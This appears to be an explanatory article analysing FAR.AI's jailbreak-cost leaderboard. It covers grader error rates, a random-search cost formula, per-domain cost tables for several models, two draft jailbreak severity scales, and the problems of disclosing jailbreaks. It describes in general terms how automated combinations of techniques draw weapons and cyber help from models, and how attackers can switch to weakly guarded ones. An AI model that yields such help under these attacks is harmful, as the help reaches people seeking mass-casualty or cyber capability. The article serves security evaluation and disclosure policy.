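A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded each answer on whether it complied with the request, whether it was relevant, and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. The researchers compared these grades with human labels for 600 answers. The model wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes, but missed 23.6% of the real successes overall and a third of those in biology.

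Timm and colleagues say that these errors don't change the comparison between models. The errors may matter more for the count of universal jailbreaks, which uses a 75% threshold. If a jailbreak works on 90% of goals and the grader misses 23.6% of the successes, the measured rate is about 69%, so the jailbreak isn't counted as universal. In biology, even a jailbreak that always worked would score about 67%.

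This may partly explain why the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any model. It can't be the full explanation, because the red teamer's combinations included ten such jailbreaks for the earlier Grok 4.3. The grader may also be less likely to miss the very clear answers that a strong jailbreak produces. Nobody knows how often it misses a success for Claude and GPT, because the 200 labelled answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in that check contained no successes.

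### Where the dollar figures come from

FAR.AI's headline costs are what it spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It must have spent roughly $3,700 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini.

But an attacker needs only one jailbreak and can stop after finding it. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost for someone who tries combinations one at a time, giving each a quick test and then checking the promising ones properly. Slightly simplified, the formula is

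cost = c · [8 + s · (103 − 8)] · (V / W) · R.

Here c is the average price of one attempt. Every combination gets 8 attempts as a quick test, and the share s that pass get 95 more. V is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is roughly how many of them would pass both tests, so the attacker can expect to try about V / W combinations to find one that does. R corrects for near-duplicates. If ten successful jailbreaks are all versions of one idea, they reveal a single weakness, and a random search is less likely to find it than to find one of ten unrelated jailbreaks.

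In an example with invented numbers, an attempt costs $0.30, W is 20, and 5% of 1,000 combinations pass the quick test. Testing one combination then takes 12.75 attempts on average, or about $3.83. The attacker expects to test 50 combinations, for a total of about $191. If R is 1.5, the total rises to about $287.

When no combination works, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. The researchers then set W to about 3, because the true success rate could still be as high as about 3 in V, at 95% confidence. In the example, the attacker would have to try at least 333 combinations and spend about $1,275.

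The $14,000 estimate for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a minimum of this kind, so it partly depends on how many combinations FAR.AI tried. If FAR.AI had tried ten times as many and still found nothing, the minimum would be about ten times as high, with no change in either model.

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
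| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

By this measure, jailbreaking Gemini costs slightly more than the $300 in FAR.AI's publicity. An attacker who skipped the quick test would pay between $719 and $954 to jailbreak Grok in the four domains where its defences failed, and between $1,900 and $6,200 to jailbreak Gemini. The models' ranking stayed the same under every assumption the researchers tried, so it is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

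According to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a $58 attack drew harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every domain tested. But in the technical report, neither the random search nor the red teamer found a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology.

These amounts are the fees for sending queries to a model, not market prices, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. Someone starting from nothing would have to build those tools, replace any accounts that the developer closed, and work out which answers were good. But a skilled attacker would need far fewer attempts than a random search, and once somebody posts a jailbreak online, others can get it for free.

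The test also didn't check whether the answers were correct. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model less capable, and Anthropic's small trial with beginners suggested the same. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss disappears as models improve, so developers probably shouldn't count on this loss.

### The weakest model that is good enough

If one model refuses, an attacker can try another. When an equally useful model costs $58 to break, raising the cost of breaking the best-guarded one from $14,000 to $28,000 protects hardly anyone. FAR.AI therefore argues that security depends on the least-guarded frontier models that people can access.

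This holds only if the model with weaker safeguards can do what the attacker wants. Grok 4.5 apparently isn't far behind Fable 5 in capability. In August, F5 Labs, part of a company that sells security products, scored Grok 4.5 at 53.8% and Fable 5 at 59.9%. On the company's security index, Fable 5 scored 98.0 and Grok 4.5 scored 45.2, the lowest of any model and down from 70.3 for Grok 4.3.

FAR.AI tested only models that run on their developers' own computers, but anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. The researchers themselves used a jailbroken version of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the harmful goals. They also used its answers to compile lists of harmful content, and GPT-5.4 mini graded the other models against those lists.

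An answer could therefore count as a success if it contained half of what DeepSeek had already supplied. This is a reasonable test of whether safeguards hold, but it can't show that jailbreaking Grok or Gemini gives an attacker anything a free model wouldn't. A stronger model may still give better answers than the lists required.

FAR.AI proposes a Minimal Standard, under which no known or easily discovered attack of the types it tested should reliably get a model to give usable help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. The standard relies only on defences that other developers already use, such as separate filters for requests and answers, probes that read activations, and monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Timm and colleagues recommend testing techniques in combination, since a model may resist each one alone but not the combination. They say that a model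 that fails the standard lacks up-to-date safeguards, but that meeting it doesn't make a model secure.

A public standard like this could pressure the developers at the bottom of the ranking, and government buyers could require it. But the ranking may go out of date quickly. In a later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, a version of Grok 4.7 ranked third with a score of 93.3, so the July results may no longer describe what xAI offers.

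On 1 December, Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, launched a broader public tracker with 17 benchmarks. The company also does private evaluations for AI developers, but says it pays for the public ones itself and controls what it publishes. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the first results showed that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. This fits with a factor that Timm and colleagues left out, which is that an attacker who keeps trying can learn from each refusal.

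### Two drafts of a severity scale

A jailbreak that is easy to find may still do very little harm. After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for jailbreaks that developers and governments could both use. It has five levels, from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. In November the Frontier Model Forum published a similar draft. Both drafts cover only cybersecurity and use the same four axes under slightly different names.

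| Axis | Anthropic's draft, July | The Forum's draft, November |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Highest if the output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts | Highest if the attacker gets roughly what the model could do without safeguards |
| Breadth | Zero if the method works on a single vulnerability | Zero for one action or target, highest for two or more unrelated kinds of attack |
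| Ease of use | Higher if the model does more of the work and the user needs less skill with models | Zero if a skilled person must steer it, highest if a novice can automate an attack |
| Ease of discovery | Zero if it takes months of specialist work or a trusted reporter keeps it secret, highest if public | Zero if it takes great expense or special access, highest if anyone can look it up |

The two drafts combine the scores differently. Anthropic adds the scores on the four axes to get a provisional level. Reviewers may not lower this level, but they may raise it, for example if no repair is likely soon or if the jailbreak revealed a previously unknown flaw in very widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0.

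The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. According to Tom's Hardware, two axes measure severity, two measure likelihood, and the total gives a rating from low to critical. Capability gain sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Without the ceiling, adding the scores could give a high total to a jailbreak that is public, broad and easy to use but barely improves on existing tools. Anthropic's draft excludes such a jailbreak only if its capability gain is exactly zero.

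At the top of the capability axis, Anthropic compares the result with what human experts can do, whereas the Forum compares it with the same model without safeguards. The Forum's comparison is probably easier for developers to test, because they have an unguarded copy and can run both on the same tasks. Anthropic's is closer to what the public cares about, but somebody has to judge what counts as expert work. Anthropic also lowers the score if many outputs are useless and only an expert could pick out the good ones.

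The Forum says that even a jailbreak with a score of zero needs attention through a company's ordinary policies and security practices.

### Why a rating can fall

Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, became public in December 2021. Anthropic uses it to illustrate how capability gain depends on the attacker's alternatives. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. If a jailbroken model finds it today, the gain is zero because every scanner detects the flaw, and the jailbreak drops to level 0.

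The Forum also compares a jailbreak with what people can already do without it, a baseline that changes over time. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic. This adds little harm, since people can already buy that service on the black market or get help from a model with fewer safeguards.

This is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but it makes the scales a poor measure of overall danger. As ordinary tools and cheap models improve, attackers can do more damage, yet the rating of any given jailbreak falls. One developer's weak safeguards can also lower the ratings for everyone else. If Grok 4.5 will help with some attack for about $58, a jailbreak that gets the same help from Fable 5 adds almost nothing. Anthropic, or any other developer in the same position, could correctly rate its own jailbreak as minor even though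 attackers would still get the help.

The baseline also depends on what somebody has tested. Under either draft, the results in Amazon's report on Fable 5 would score about zero for capability gain, because by Anthropic's account much weaker models could reproduce them. That score would not measure what the same bypass could do on a harder target, and a developer who wants a low rating has little reason to test one.

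Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* supports a severity scale for jailbreaks, modelled on CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. It argues that a security problem nobody can fully solve needs a common measure of severity, so that organisations know what to deal with first. Software companies took two decades to learn this. Earlier attempts to score jailbreaks include the system described in 0DIN's *Quantifying the Unruly*, which was also modelled on CVSS.

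Jailbreaks are only partly comparable to software flaws. A software flaw remains until somebody changes the code, and anyone with a copy of that version can confirm it. A jailbreak may work on some attempts and fail on others, and the developer can retrain the classifier without announcing a new version, so two honest testers may score the same jailbreak differently within a week.

A rating also describes what a technique could do, not what happened when somebody used it. Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's view that people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as access to private data or actions by an automated system. A minor jailbreak of an assistant that can open a company's files could do more damage than a serious jailbreak of a chatbot with no access to anything.

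The Forum called its draft Version 1.0, asked for comments until 21 December 2026 and advised against relying on it before then. It plans to try the scale on a range of jailbreaks. Governments may use other criteria. According to Semafor's *View*, the White House discussed with OpenAI and Anthropic a framework for judging the cybersecurity risks of frontier models, but doesn't intend to publish it. The article also cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only the top models from US developers and exempt cheaper ones. That exemption may be a mistake if an attacker can switch to a cheaper model that is good enough.

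### Reporting a jailbreak

Companies learn about many jailbreaks from outside reports. Anthropic takes reports about Fable 5 through HackerOne. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have had an agreement to share information since March 2025, and in February 2026 the Forum published an update on the sharing of threats and vulnerabilities.

An AI Frontiers article nevertheless argues that the disclosure of jailbreaks is broken because outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find, which matters more now that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. One of its two writers also worked on FAR.AI's test, so he has experience of reporting jailbreaks to several companies and an interest in making it easier.

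One obstacle is that honest testing looks like an attack. FAR.AI sent several hundred thousand prompts, and a monitor that counts blocked requests should flag a researcher who does this on an ordinary account. Independent researchers without an exemption from bans, such as the one UK AISI has, may lose access before they have anything to report. This will happen more often as developers get better at spotting patterns across requests.

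Reporting to one company may also not be enough. Some of the techniques in FAR.AI's test worked on both Grok and Gemini and in most domains, and Vassilev told NIST that attackers who find a flaw in one company's system usually try it on others soon afterwards. A researcher therefore has to contact every developer whose model might be affected, and can't safely publish until all of them have fixed the flaw.

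The suspension of Fable 5, which followed a report from Amazon's researchers, may have made matters worse. A developer who expects a suspension has less reason to invite reports, and a researcher may hesitate to send one. A severity scale that both sides accepted would help, since reports could then include a rating, but someone other than the developer would have to be able to check it.

Checking the results requires details that an attacker would also want. Timm and colleagues sent their full results to the developers before publication and removed the working parts from the public version. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the rest. That seems a reasonable compromise, but it leaves FAR.AI to decide who counts as established, and a newcomer who doubts the results can't repeat the test.
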